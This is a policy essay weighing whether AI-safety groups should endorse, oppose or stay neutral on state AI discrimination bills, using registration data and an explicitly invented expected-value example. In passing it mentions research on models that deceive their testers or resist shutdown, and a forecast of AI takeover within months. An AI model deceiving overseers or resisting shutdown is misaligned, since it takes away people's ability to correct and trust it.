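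Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, though it placed fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds. Because the test forced people to choose, a low score doesn't mean they dismiss the danger. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also drew modest interest, particularly from Trump voters and the oldest respondents, and help with such weapons is one of the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers. So an advocate could argue for a frontier bill without mentioning extinction or relying on another group's issue.

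The results are discouraging for discrimination bills. Inequality, the closest of the six themes to discrimination, was among the weaker ones, though it did best with people aged 25 to 34. Trippenbach and colleagues list AI bias alongside human extinction as something that can seem abstract and remote from daily life. Colorado's act would not have addressed the fear about jobs either, since it regulated how employers choose between applicants but left them free to replace workers with software. On this evidence, a safety group that wants to win over voters should approach a union or a parents' organization first. The reason to court civil-rights groups would have to be their lawyers, their lobbyists and their standing with particular legislators.

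### A shared cause

McCoy calls job losses, surveillance and data centers symptoms of a deeper problem, which is that billionaire investors and executives who answer to nobody want to concentrate power in their companies. If he is right, people who fear extinction and people who fear for their jobs have the same opponent, and they can work together without agreeing on how capable AI will become. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* likewise treats concentrated power and wealth as something people can oppose together for different reasons.

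This fits some harms better than others. When a teenager dies by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, the family's complaint is often against a frontier developer, which chose how to test the product and when to release it. The same company might one day lose control of a far more capable model. But the dispatcher's complaint is against a trucking company in Denver and a software vendor that may have thirty employees and a model that runs on a laptop. The vendor's tool would keep marking down older applicants even if every frontier developer closed.

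The argument gets stronger as vendors build their hiring and lending products on frontier models. Even so, Colorado's act put its heavier duties on deployers, so most of the companies it covered would have been customers of the AI industry, many of them small compared with any frontier lab.

### Shared tools, checked against Colorado's act

A more practical version of the argument is that once a government has set up legal measures for one AI harm, it can extend them to others, including catastrophes. Trippenbach and colleagues start from the suicides linked to chatbots, which coincided with a jump in Google searches for AI regulation in August 2025. Lawmakers who respond to those deaths could require safety testing before release, independent audits, transparency, whistleblower protection and liability for harm. The same argument applies to incident reports.

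They had chatbots in mind, and a discrimination law may contain quite different machinery. The table compares Colorado's 2024 act with California's SB 53.

| Tool | Colorado's act | California's SB 53 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Vendor describes its tests for performance and bias | Large developer summarizes its catastrophic-risk assessments | Form only |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required, but developer discloses outside evaluators' role | None |
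| Public disclosure | Types of high-risk system, and how the company manages discrimination risk | Framework for managing catastrophic risk | Form only |
| Incident reports | Discrimination, to the attorney general within 90 days | Critical safety incidents, to the emergency office within 15 days | Form only |
| Whistleblower protection | None | Covers employees who report dangers | None |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care | Penalties for breaking the act's own rules | Slight |
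| Notice, reasons and appeals | Owed to the person affected | None | None |

Colorado's act does not require independent audits or protect whistleblowers, so it would not have helped an engineer who leaked alarming test results from a frontier lab. Its incident reports resemble those in safety bills, but they would have alerted the state's attorney general to a tool that was rejecting older dispatchers, not to a model that had escaped its developer's control. The notices and appeals, which would have helped the dispatcher most, are no use against a catastrophe.

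AI safety and discrimination bills are most alike on liability, at least if the safety bill is SB 1047, which used the same reasonable care standard as Colorado's discrimination act. Court rulings on what counts as reasonable care by an AI developer in one field might have guided judges in the other. Colorado's act has been repealed, however, so it will not produce any such rulings.

The claim is stronger if it is about staff. An attorney general who hires three engineers to read impact assessments could also have them read a frontier developer's safety framework. They would know how to question a company's documents and spot an evasive answer. But they wouldn't know how to tell whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, so the state would still need other experts to assess the risks that matter most to catastrophic-risk advocates.

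The shared-tools claim is mostly wrong about Colorado's act, but it is a better guide to what advocates might ask for. A clause protecting any employee who reports a serious danger from AI would cover workers at both the hiring-tool vendor and the frontier lab, and it would cost the trucking company almost nothing. Advocates could offer to endorse a discrimination bill in return for such a clause.

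### The junior partner

The sponsors might well drop such a clause, as Leicht expects sponsors of child-safety bills to do with frontier provisions. Suppose the discrimination bill is two votes short, and two senators will support it if the whistleblower clause is removed. It would be odd for the civil-rights groups, which have worked on the bill for years, to lose it over a clause that somebody else wanted, and Leicht sees few reasons to think they would take the risk.

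He also thinks advocates misjudge what public anger can get them. Legislators can usually answer a popular complaint with a narrow law. Parents who are angry about chatbots may be satisfied with age checks, which do nothing about frontier risk. A politician could then win their votes without supporting the provisions safety advocates want. Uniting against the federal moratorium was easier than agreeing on what to enact, and agreement gets harder as proposals become more specific.

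Leicht thinks industry money could drive child-safety groups and AI safety advocates apart. The child-safety groups might notice that lobbyists leave them alone when AI safety advocates aren't involved, and stop inviting the advocates.

An alliance can also limit what safety advocates accept. In mid-2026 two members of the House, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, presented a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have turned the most ambitious state frontier rules into federal law and preempted many other state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran ads against Trahan. Leicht complains that the ads left out the draft's safety merits and linked preemption to civil-rights violations and school shootings. He thinks unions and child-safety groups would never trade away state laws for narrow frontier rules, and that safety groups risk acting like "three labor unions in a trenchcoat."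 The alliance may not explain the ads, though, since Bullock also objected to the draft's preemption.

Leicht's objection is strongest against putting safety clauses inside other people's bills, where allies can bargain them away. A group that endorses a discrimination bill as it stands has no clause to lose. It hopes its allies will later support a separate frontier bill, as labor and civil-society groups supported SB 53. They might not, but they can't bargain that bill away while negotiating their own.

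### Alliances held together by words

Another worry is that allies may agree only because they use the same words for different things, which some people in the field call a conflationary alliance. In March 2026, faith groups, unions, conservative media figures and progressive organizations issued a joint declaration on AI. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) announced it for the Future of Life Institute. Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were all "fighting for the same thing." One of the declaration's priorities was "Keeping Humans In Charge." A union member could take that to mean that a manager, not an algorithm, decides who gets fired, while a safety researcher would probably think of a model that can't resist shutdown.

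On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. Sanders's office describes it in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity." The bill would ban new data centers until Congress passed laws to make AI safe and effective, share its economic gains and stop it from raising electricity prices. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* points out that the bill never defines "safe" or "effective" and offers no route to an international treaty. Sanders talked at length about extinction when he announced the bill, while Ocasio-Cortez used "existential" to describe immigration enforcement, deepfakes and electricity costs.

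Transformer concludes that safety is "a very junior partner" in this coalition. A reader of the magazine Asterisk replied that the bill's conditions for lifting its export controls put AI safety and existential risk first, ahead of workers and the environment, and that a bill with no chance of passing can still build a coalition. That may be so, but listing safety first achieves little if the partners don't believe in the danger. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* notes that some opponents of AI dismiss extinction warnings as industry hype, and that people who have stopped their local data center may then lose interest. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that only one of 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI mentioned "takeover."

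In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues that a mass movement would be hard to steer back once it had drifted toward campaigning on discrimination or the environment, or toward general hostility to technology. Road-safety campaigners can change their demands when deaths don't fall, but an AI safety movement would have no similar measure of extinction risk to guide it, and what counts as good frontier policy keeps changing. He prefers separate organizations with narrow constituencies, and he praises Encode for combining youth advocacy with legislation on child sexual abuse material.

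PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development, welcomes people with any reason for concern as long as they accept its proposed solutions, its organizing director, Felix de Simone, told Transformer. An alliance over a discrimination bill can work the same way. For a safety group, signing a letter supporting such a bill is a much more specific commitment than joining a movement against "unaccountable AI," because the bill defines its terms over many pages.

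### Getting onto the agenda

Alliance-builders can grant much of this, because they think the alternative is to have no partners and no clause. A provision that colleagues will probably cut still has a better chance of becoming law than a proposal that no legislator takes up. Transformer argues that existential risk, already last among the public's concerns, may have to join other causes to get a hearing. Its earlier analysis of the Sanders bill, though critical, allows that populism may be the only route to strong rules, since hoping for them from technocrats looks naive in the current climate. Trippenbach and colleagues share Leicht's doubts about a movement devoted only to catastrophic risk, and therefore conclude that campaigns should begin with jobs and children.

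The evidence for this reply is thin. Transformer acknowledges that there are no hard numbers showing that a broader movement would pass AI laws more easily. A small chance of securing a clause justifies the alliance only if the clause's benefits outweigh the alliance's harms, and people who fear blame by association dispute that they do.

The reply also applies better to Congress than to the states. California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier laws, so the issue can reach a legislature's agenda without a mass movement, although SB 53 did have a broad coalition behind it. By mid-2026 Leicht was describing federal policy as an erratic licensing regime run by executive order, and he expects AI safety to become a mainstream concern simply because companies are building systems smarter than people. If he's right, advocates will need allies more for getting a strong law passed than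 for getting the subject raised. A civil-rights group could help a great deal with that, but only if it cared enough about the frontier bill to use its own influence on it.

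## The case for staying neutral

To endorse or oppose a discrimination bill, a safety group needs a view on hiring software, and many of these groups have no particular reason to have one. Their staff study whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, or whether it deceives the people testing it. A group can stay neutral to avoid a hard choice, but it can also do so because it has decided to speak only about what it knows.

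### What it takes to hold a position

California's AB 1018 illustrates how much a group would have to learn. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic member of the State Assembly, wrote the bill to regulate automated decisions in much the way Colorado's act did. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), a 24-page staff analysis, lists sixteen areas the bill covered, including adoption, pretrial release, elections and insurance. Credit unions and other lenders objected that the right to appeal a decision would force them to return to manual underwriting of a kind mortgage lenders had hardly used for thirty years. A consumer lawyer could probably judge whether that problem was real or exaggerated by lobbyists, but someone who tests models for dangerous capabilities would have to trust one side or spend weeks finding out.

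A group that endorses a bill also has to keep following it after sending the first letter. In July 2025 Bauer-Kahan agreed to remove people's right to opt out of automated decisions, drop audits of deployers and delay audits of developers until 2030. In September the Senate also exempted generative AI systems, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025). A group that had endorsed the bill in April for its opt-out and audits had to decide within five months whether it still supported the amended version.

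Frontier bills raise questions that safety groups can answer. An early version of SB 1047 exempted developers who could show, before training a model, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. CalChamber called this a catch-22. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) partly agrees, and the committee's amendments removed the exemption. Legislators facing such a problem need advice from people who know how developers train and test models.

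Specialization may also earn trust. A legislator can't check every claim in every letter, so she relies on the sender's reputation. If a safety group also writes about lending and rents, it will take some of its claims from allies, and an error in one of them could make her doubt what the group tells her about frontier models.

A lobby may lose influence by taking positions outside its expertise, but not every lobby does. The Service Employees International Union (SEIU) in California and CalChamber both took positions on SB 1047, SB 53, AB 1018 and AB 1018's predecessor, AB 2930, and both are still influential. Legislators listen to them on any subject because they have members. A safety group with twelve employees and no members has little to offer except its expertise, so it has more to lose by straying from it.

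### Explaining superhuman AI

Some advocates have a different reason for leaving hiring tools alone. They argued in 2026 that the movement's main problem is getting people to understand what is happening. AI companies are trying to build systems more capable than any human, and to have AI take over improving AI. There is no established science of controlling such a system's goals. Competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. People who hear this tend to picture a much better chatbot, even if they work at AI companies. If an advocate then brings up a biased hiring tool, a senator may conclude that both problems come from faulty software.

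How much weight this argument deserves depends on which policies would help. The advocates who make it favor drastic ones, such as banning private individuals from owning more than eight AI chips or negotiating an international pause with China. Governments are unlikely to adopt these unless officials understand the danger fairly accurately. The advocates concede that they would think differently if a useful and politically feasible policy simply needed a bigger coalition. Someone who believes SB 53 is such a policy should find the argument less convincing, since a legislator could vote for SB 53 without any opinion on superintelligence.

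If a group adds its name to a list of fifty supporters and never mentions the bill again, hardly anyone will be confused about what it stands for. But a group that publicly campaigns for or against a discrimination bill will confuse people, because reporters will start calling it about hiring software. Opposition is the worse choice in this respect because it works as a signal only if people notice it.

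### Between silence and support

A neutral group can still comment on a bill. When legislative staff were estimating the cost of AB 1018, California's State Water Board told them that the definition of an automated decision system was vague enough to include Excel workbooks, and that compliance would probably cost the board millions of dollars a year. The board is not listed as a supporter or an opponent. If a discrimination bill defined "developer" so loosely that it covered anyone who releases a general-purpose model, a safety group could similarly propose better wording and leave the rest of the bill to others. However, a group whose comments only find fault will look like an opponent.

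"Support if amended" commits a group further. Worker, consumer and civil-rights organizations took this position on Bauer-Kahan's earlier bill, according to Consumer Reports' *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) records five changes they wanted, including one to stop companies from escaping the bill by having a person rubber-stamp the software's recommendation. Bauer-Kahan offered amendments on three of the five, and Consumer Reports switched to full support after she strengthened the bill further. Sixteen organizations were registered as "support if amended" in April 2024, and by July twelve of them were on the Senate Judiciary Committee's list of supporters.

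Staying neutral to gain bargaining power works, but it postpones an endorsement rather than avoiding one. A safety group that asks for a whistleblower clause and gets it has to support the whole bill, including the parts about mortgages.

The reverse position is "oppose unless amended." In its *Senate Floor Alert* (2025), the Judicial Council of California, which sets policy for the state's courts, urged senators to vote against AB 1018 unless they excluded the courts. The council agreed that people shouldn't hand over their decisions to machines. Yet the Senate's floor analysis lists it as an opponent, just above the health insurer Kaiser Permanente, without mentioning its condition. A group with a subtle position can't rely on the official list to convey it and will have to explain it to legislators in person.

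Groups can also write jointly about process without endorsing any bill, for example to ask for a hearing or for more time to read amendments. Asking for more time would have been reasonable on SB 53. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the final changes went into print late in the week before the hearing, and some groups may not have had time to update their positions.

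The campaign against a federal moratorium on state AI laws was a much larger effort of roughly this type, since safety groups could join it without endorsing any particular state law. Safety groups' help with such a campaign may be worth more to a civil-rights group than another endorsement of a California bill.

### Many organizations with different stances

Leicht wants the field to have separate organizations, each able to work with a different political camp. The field would then not need a single stance. He argues that a handful of groups in Washington now dominate the subject, and that they have mostly bet on the same broad alliance against preemption. A legislator who worries about frontier AI but disagrees with that alliance about privacy, copyright or the economy has few people to turn to.

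He imagines three presidential candidates. The first is on the unorthodox right and won't listen to a donor with roots in the Democratic establishment. The second is a pro-technology moderate who might want a narrow frontier rule but can't be seen with the usual supporters of regulation. The third is a left-wing populist who distrusts anyone connected to an AI company. No single organization could talk to all three, and the field can't give up on whole political camps because a bill needs sixty votes in the Senate.

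Leicht's proposal clearly applies to discrimination bills, though he isn't discussing them here. A safety group with union ties could endorse AB 1018, a group close to Republicans could oppose it, and a technical group could say nothing. All three could still support the same frontier bill.

Leicht accepts that such groups would sometimes fight one another in public, and he rather welcomes it, because nobody yet knows which safety policy or message is best. He also takes seriously the argument for consolidation, which is that Democrats will drive technology regulation, no Democrat can win against labor and child-safety groups, and the field should therefore put its money behind one strategy those groups can accept. He replies that money has sharply diminishing returns. Once an organization has found a message that works and a few politicians willing to carry it, further spending mostly goes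 into expensive elections that it may lose. The practical difficulty is that a new organization needs time to hire experienced staff and build some record of its own before people in Washington will trust it.

### Who registered on which bill

California legislative staff publish lists of the organizations that register a position on a bill, so it is possible to check what groups have done. In both 2024 and 2025, legislators considered a frontier AI bill and a broad bill on automated decisions. The table counts "oppose unless amended" as opposition.

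| | 2024: SB 1047 (frontier) and AB 2930 (decisions) | 2025: SB 53 (frontier) and AB 1018 (decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the frontier bill | 39 | 54 |
| Supporters of the decisions bill | 13 | 57 |
| Supporters of both | 1 | 6 |
| Opponents of the frontier bill | 21 | 9 |
| Opponents of the decisions bill | 43 | 85 |
| Opponents of both | 10 | 8 |

The counts are a little rough. For AB 2930, they include supporters listed in July 2024, after the amendments, but opponents listed in either April or July. The 85 opponents of AB 1018 include at least one duplicate. The number of shared supporters in 2025 rises from six to seven if Tech Oversight California and the Tech Oversight Project count as one organization.

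No organization that works mainly on catastrophic risk registered a position on either decisions bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and the Secure AI Project all sponsored frontier bills but did not register on the decisions bills. Encode's absence is the most surprising, because it began as a campaign against algorithmic bail scores. The one sponsor of the frontier bills that did register was Economic Security California Action, which co-sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53 and supported both decisions bills, but it works mainly on economic policy. It was also the only one of those sponsors among the 48 signatories of the coalition letter in EPIC's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

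In California, safety groups have in practice stayed neutral. They may have chosen to, or they may have had nobody free to write a letter taking a position.

Some industry lobbies oppose nearly every AI bill. Eight of SB 53's nine opponents also opposed AB 1018, including CalChamber, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, and fifteen of SB 1047's 21 opponents opposed AB 1018 a year later. But roughly nine in ten of AB 1018's opponents did not register opposition to SB 53. They were hospitals, banks, insurers, staffing agencies and local chambers of commerce, and a law for frontier developers would have placed no requirements on them.

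Other organizations also treated SB 53 and AB 1018 as separate matters. The University of California, for example, supported SB 53, which provided for a public computing cluster that might be housed there. It opposed AB 1018, which its health system expected to cost $42 million initially and about $24 million a year after that.

AB 2930 also had supporters in industry and opponents in civil society. Microsoft and the software company Workday supported it in April 2024. By July its opponents included ACLU California Action and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which thought that one set of standards couldn't suit so many kinds of decision. A safety group that endorsed the bill to please civil-liberties organizations would have been at odds with two of the best known.

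All these figures come from one state. No dedicated safety group signed Colorado's coalition letter, which fits the pattern, but a single letter is weaker evidence than a full register. Safety groups in New York and Texas may have behaved differently.

### How others read silence

Allies may take neutrality for indifference, and organizers who have lost two bills have reason to remember which groups never wrote a letter of support. AB 2930 died in 2024 without a vote on the Senate floor. AB 1018 passed the Assembly 50 to 16 and then stalled in the Senate. OCBC's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), a notice from a business council in Orange County, reports that AB 1018 came back in August 2026 in a much narrower form. The bill then missed the end-of-session deadline and died, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*.

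So far, supporters of the discrimination bills don't seem to have held safety groups' neutrality against the frontier bills. SEIU California and TechEquity Action sponsored AB 1018 and got no help on it from any dedicated safety group, yet they supported SB 53 the same month their own bill stalled. Bauer-Kahan had an even better opportunity to retaliate, because she chaired the Assembly committee that heard both frontier bills. Her committee's staff described SB 1047's requirements as the "bare minimum" Californians should expect, and the committee passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 10 votes to 0. Economic Security California Action may also have earned goodwill for its co-sponsors by supporting her bills.

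Most of AB 1018's supporters, including Consumer Reports, EPIC and Public Citizen, didn't register a position on SB 53. This could be due to resentment, or they could just be sticking to their own subject. If it's the latter, a safety group that stays neutral on AB 1018 has little reason to complain, since it is doing the same.

Opponents of a bill may take a safety group's silence for consent. A business lobbyist could tell a senator that safety groups have no objection to AB 1018 because they like regulation of every kind. A group has a decent answer if it has already published a rule, for example that it takes positions only on bills about catastrophic risk from the most capable models. No one can then infer its opinion of AB 1018 from its silence, since it would also stay silent on a bill it detested. But the group has to follow the rule every time. If it speaks out against one bad discrimination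 bill, people will assume that it approves of the next one it ignores. The rule also needs to cover mixed bills such as Texas's HB 1709, where a safety group could have commented on the proposed AI council without taking a position on the hiring rules.

Opponents may also refuse to treat Leicht's separate organizations as separate. He warns that critics can easily attack a tight cluster of groups linked to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that funded much early work on AI safety. But he expects the money for the new groups to come largely from employees of a few AI companies, so a critic could connect them all to the same donors. If one group endorsed a discrimination bill while another opposed it, a suspicious senator might think they had agreed to take opposite sides. New names won't fix this. SB 53's list of supporters, for example, includes Encode three times, as Encode,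 Encode AI Corporation and Encode Justice. Leicht's better answer is that critics have trouble portraying national-security hawks as effective altruists when their backgrounds are plainly different, so his proposal depends on recruiting such people to run the new groups.

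## The quantities that decide the choice

Two people can agree that frontier-safety laws matter most and still disagree about whether to sign a letter supporting a discrimination bill. Usually they have different answers to four factual questions:

1. How much does blame by association cost frontier-safety bills? This depends on how likely it is to matter at all, and on how far it lowers a bill's chance of passing if it does.
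2. How much of that loss does each stance remove?
3. How likely are civil-rights, consumer and labor groups to withdraw their help in response to each stance?
4. How much does their withdrawal lower a frontier bill's chance of passing?

People who favor open opposition expect association with the bills to do serious damage and think a public letter would prevent much of it. McCoy's argument for a wide alliance depends mostly on the fourth question, and Leicht would estimate a smaller loss there than McCoy does. Groups that stay neutral are relying on an assumption about the third question, that few allies will punish silence.

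Whether the discrimination bill is a good law is a separate matter, and partly a value judgment.

### A worked example

Endorsing makes a convenient baseline, since a group that endorses gives its allies no reason to leave and does nothing to distance itself from the bill. The gain from choosing another stance is then:

net gain = (chance that association matters × *L* × share of *L* the stance removes) − (chance that allies withdraw × loss if they do)

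*L* is the drop in the frontier bill's chance of passing if association matters. If *L* is 0.10, a 50% chance falls to 40%.

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that association matters, and the loss *L* is 0.10. Opposing the discrimination bill removes half of that loss, and staying neutral removes a fifth. Allies have a 0.4 chance of withdrawing if the group opposes the bill and a 0.05 chance if it stays neutral, and their withdrawal lowers the frontier bill's chance of passing by 0.08.

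| | Endorse | Stay neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association loss avoided | 0 | 0.3 × 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.006 | 0.3 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.015 |
| Expected ally loss | 0 | 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.004 | 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.032 |
| Net gain over endorsing | 0 | +0.002 | −0.017 |

Neutrality is slightly better than endorsing, and opposing is clearly worse than both, but the order depends on *L*. Neutrality beats endorsing when *L* is above about 0.07. Opposing beats endorsing above about 0.21, but it beats neutrality only above about 0.31, because neutrality avoids some of the loss and angers few allies. A loss of 0.31 would cut a bill's chances from 50% to about 20%.

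The ranking depends on the ratio between the two losses, so dividing both by ten would not change it. With these invented probabilities, opposing is the best stance only if association, when it matters, does almost four times as much damage as losing the allies.

Neutrality's lead over endorsing is fragile. It disappears if the chance that association matters is 0.2 instead of 0.3, or if the chance that neutral groups lose their allies is 0.075 instead of 0.05, and nobody can estimate these chances that precisely. The result against opposing is more robust. Even if opposing removed the whole association loss, it would still do slightly worse than endorsing at *L* = 0.10. But if the chance that allies withdraw were 0.16 instead of 0.4, opposing would do about as well as neutrality. Someone who wants to oppose these bills should therefore find out how civil-rights groups would react.

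### How big the losses could be

The Waxman–Markey climate bill, which passed the House in 2009 and failed in the Senate, gives some sense of scale. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against it, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from the University of Chicago's energy-policy institute. Economists used market prices to infer which firms expected to gain or lose from the bill, then compared this with each firm's spending. emLab's *The social cost of political lobbying around climate policy* reports that the combined lobbying cut the bill's chance of enactment by 13 percentage points. For opposing to beat neutrality in the example, association would have to do more than twice that much damage. That seems like a lot to expect from a mistaken link between two bills, although the 13 points are what remained after supporters' lobbying offset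 some of the opponents'.

The invented figure for the harm from losing allies may also be too high. *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) examines 538 energy policies that Congress considered in 2007 and 2008. It estimates that one lobbying group would have to spend at least $3 million to change a policy's chance of enactment by 1.2 percentage points, even if nobody else lobbied. At that rate, a change of 8 points would cost at least $20 million. The model leaves out environmental groups, so it doesn't show what public-interest groups can achieve. If the harm from losing allies were only 0.02 and *L* stayed at 0.10, opposing would become the best of the three stances, with a net gain of 0.007 against 0.005 for neutrality. But if ordinary lobbying has so little effect, *L* may well be smaller too.

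An ally that withdraws may just stop supporting a bill, or it may start opposing it. *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022) used records of the positions organizations took on bills in Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, and found that lobbying predicted what happened to a bill, especially when the lobbying opposed it. So an ally that stops writing support letters probably hurts a frontier bill less than one that testifies against it. By the same reasoning, association with discrimination bills would do the most harm if it led hospitals and banks, which fought California's AB 1018 but mostly ignored SB 53, to start opposing frontier bills.

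Butler and Miller also found that lobbying strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda but didn't win votes in committee. Allies may therefore matter most when a committee chair is deciding which bills to take up. LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress* offers a reason: chairs have little agenda space and prefer bills that can advance, and support from varied interests is an early sign that a bill might advance.

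How much of the association loss a stance removes depends on why people link the bills. A reader of Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional asked whether Texas's HB 1709 had also come from "ai safety insiders", and a public letter opposing the bill would have answered that question. The letter would have done less to answer Reason Foundation's *Proposed artificial intelligence legislation would drive innovation out of Texas*, which suggested that HB 1709 might be gaining support among Democrats because it resembled SB 1047. It would have done less because that complaint is about what the bills contain, whoever supports them.

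*L* will also differ between legislatures. In Hyperdimensional's *Texas Plows Ahead*, Ball argues that broad discrimination bills make sense only if the law can punish disparate impact, since a firm gains nothing by documenting that it isn't discriminating on purpose. He connects disparate impact with conservative complaints about diversity programs and "wokeness". If he's right, association with such a bill would hurt a frontier bill more in Austin than in Sacramento.

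### What the discrimination bill itself is worth

The formula includes only the frontier bill, so it leaves out the dispatcher in Denver. A group that cares about her can add a second term, but it first has to decide how much it values the discrimination bill.

Better data on costs wouldn't settle that, because two people can agree on how many assessments a bill would require and still disagree about the bill. In *Texas Plows Ahead*, Ball lists seven uses of AI in hiring one person, from drafting the job description to setting the salary. He says each would probably need its own impact assessment, and gives this as a reason to reject HB 1709. One of his readers replied that most of these uses have a history of discrimination, and that regulating them matters because they are so common.

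Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safety group's endorsement raises the discrimination bill's chance of passing by 0.01 compared with neutrality, and its opposition lowers that chance by 0.02. Let *m* be the value of the discrimination bill as a fraction of the value of the frontier bill. Compared with endorsing, neutrality loses an extra 0.01 × *m*, and opposing loses an extra 0.03 × *m*. At *L* = 0.10, neutrality's advantage over endorsing disappears if *m* is above 0.2, that is, if five such discrimination bills are worth more than one frontier bill. Someone who thinks that preventing a catastrophe makes the frontier bill a hundred times more valuable than the discrimination bill can ignore these extra losses.

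If the group thinks the bill is harmful, *m* is negative and opposing looks more attractive. But opposing is better than staying neutral only if the group thinks the bill is at least about 95% as harmful as the frontier bill is good. Few safety advocates would think it that harmful, even if they accept all of Ball's criticisms. With these numbers, the group's view of the bill's merits can easily determine whether it should endorse or stay neutral, but will rarely justify opposing.

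Keeping the two judgments apart helps because people are tempted to believe whatever suits their alliances. Masley, a blogger who is very worried about advanced AI, is known for correcting false claims about the environmental impact of data centers. Many people ask him why he doesn't go along with those claims for the sake of AI safety. A group that exaggerated the benefits of AB 1018 to please its supporters would be giving in to the same pressure.

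### Repeated dealings and a shared reputation

The formula covers one choice about one bill, but the same organizations meet again every year. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) suggests that people focused on near-term and long-term AI risks could work together through an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from constitutional law in which people set aside their deeper disagreements and cooperate on policies they both want. The two communities could stay separate and have some projects of their own. Under such an agreement, a safety group could stay out of the debate over AB 1018 without letting its partners down, but campaigning against the bill would attack a partner's project. Because the groups will meet again, opposing the bill would harm a safety group more than staying neutral, unless it can later repair the relationship.

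Some evidence suggests that allies tolerate neutrality. On September 16, 2026, twenty organizations signed a letter asking Senate leaders for binding government safety standards for advanced AI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signers included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, which had supported AB 1018 without help from any dedicated safety group.

A safety group's choice also affects the rest of the movement. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* argues that safety advocates who take up other causes use up credibility they share with the whole movement. It compares them to an astronomer who warns of an approaching asteroid but also posts about zoning reform between television appearances, which makes people start to doubt that the asteroid is real. The essay recommends that safety organizations take no institutional position on anything but AI safety, which would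 rule out opposing a discrimination bill as well as endorsing one.

Outsiders lump the field together. According to Transformer, the public can hardly distinguish AI safety from effective altruism. It cites a former Biden official who told Politico that Silicon Valley places effective altruists just to the right of Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they "are the devil".

A small group that opposes a discrimination bill alone might convince a senator that it is choosy about regulation, but the senator could still think that other safety groups like all of it. An angry civil-rights coalition, however, might stop helping every safety group. The field would then bear most of the loss of allies and get only a small part of the benefit. Leicht's separate organizations would reduce this problem if allies believed they were really separate.

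### How much time is left

The time left before very capable AI affects the choice mainly because allies' goodwill takes years to bring benefits. Suppose allies who withdraw stay away for three yearly sessions, each with a similar frontier bill, while association hurts only the first bill. The total loss from their withdrawal is then 0.24 instead of 0.08. Neutrality beats endorsing only if *L* is above 0.20, and opposing beats neutrality only if *L* is above 0.93, which is more than most bills could lose. A long horizon therefore favors endorsing. But if businesses also resent the discrimination law for three years, the association loss triples too and the original ranking returns. The effect of a long horizon therefore depends on whether the allies' withdrawal or the harm from association lasts longer.

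Some forecasters think there may not be time for three sessions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, AI will probably reach the point in 2027 where a company would rather keep its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover could happen within 6 to 12 months, that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, and that many others remain skeptical.

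Such forecasts also change quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one author's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. By November, AI was speeding up research by an amount that had a less than 4% chance under even the group's most aggressive model forecast, made less than three months earlier. Advocates would be unwise to choose a stance that makes sense only if AI arrives in a particular year.

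Congress could also shorten the period in which state-level goodwill is useful. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes Trahan and Obernolte's proposal. If it became law, a safety group that had endorsed a state discrimination bill to win allies might have to wait three years to ask them for help with many kinds of state AI law.

With only one session left, future goodwill matters little, and a single bill may matter more than anything that comes later. A safety group then loses less by offending its allies, but the choice is the same as in the one-bill example, where opposing beats neutrality only if *L* is above 0.31. A short horizon also reduces the benefit of opposing, because a public letter needs time to change a group's reputation among lawmakers.

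The allies' help may also be worth more on the one bill that matters. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called a bill under negotiation in the Senate the one most likely to lead to action that year, though the parties still disagreed about how far it should go. A safety group that attacked a discrimination bill during such talks could lose Consumer Reports' support just when it wanted another signature. Endorsing a state bill would do little to help the talks, so a group that expects only one more chance has good reason to stay neutral and devote its staff time to the Senate.

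## Whether backlash against discrimination laws has reached frontier laws

Opposing a broad discrimination bill is worthwhile only if association with such bills greatly harms frontier bills. Colorado enacted the first broad discrimination law in May 2024, so there are now two and a half years of votes, vetoes, lawsuits and campaign spending to check for that harm.

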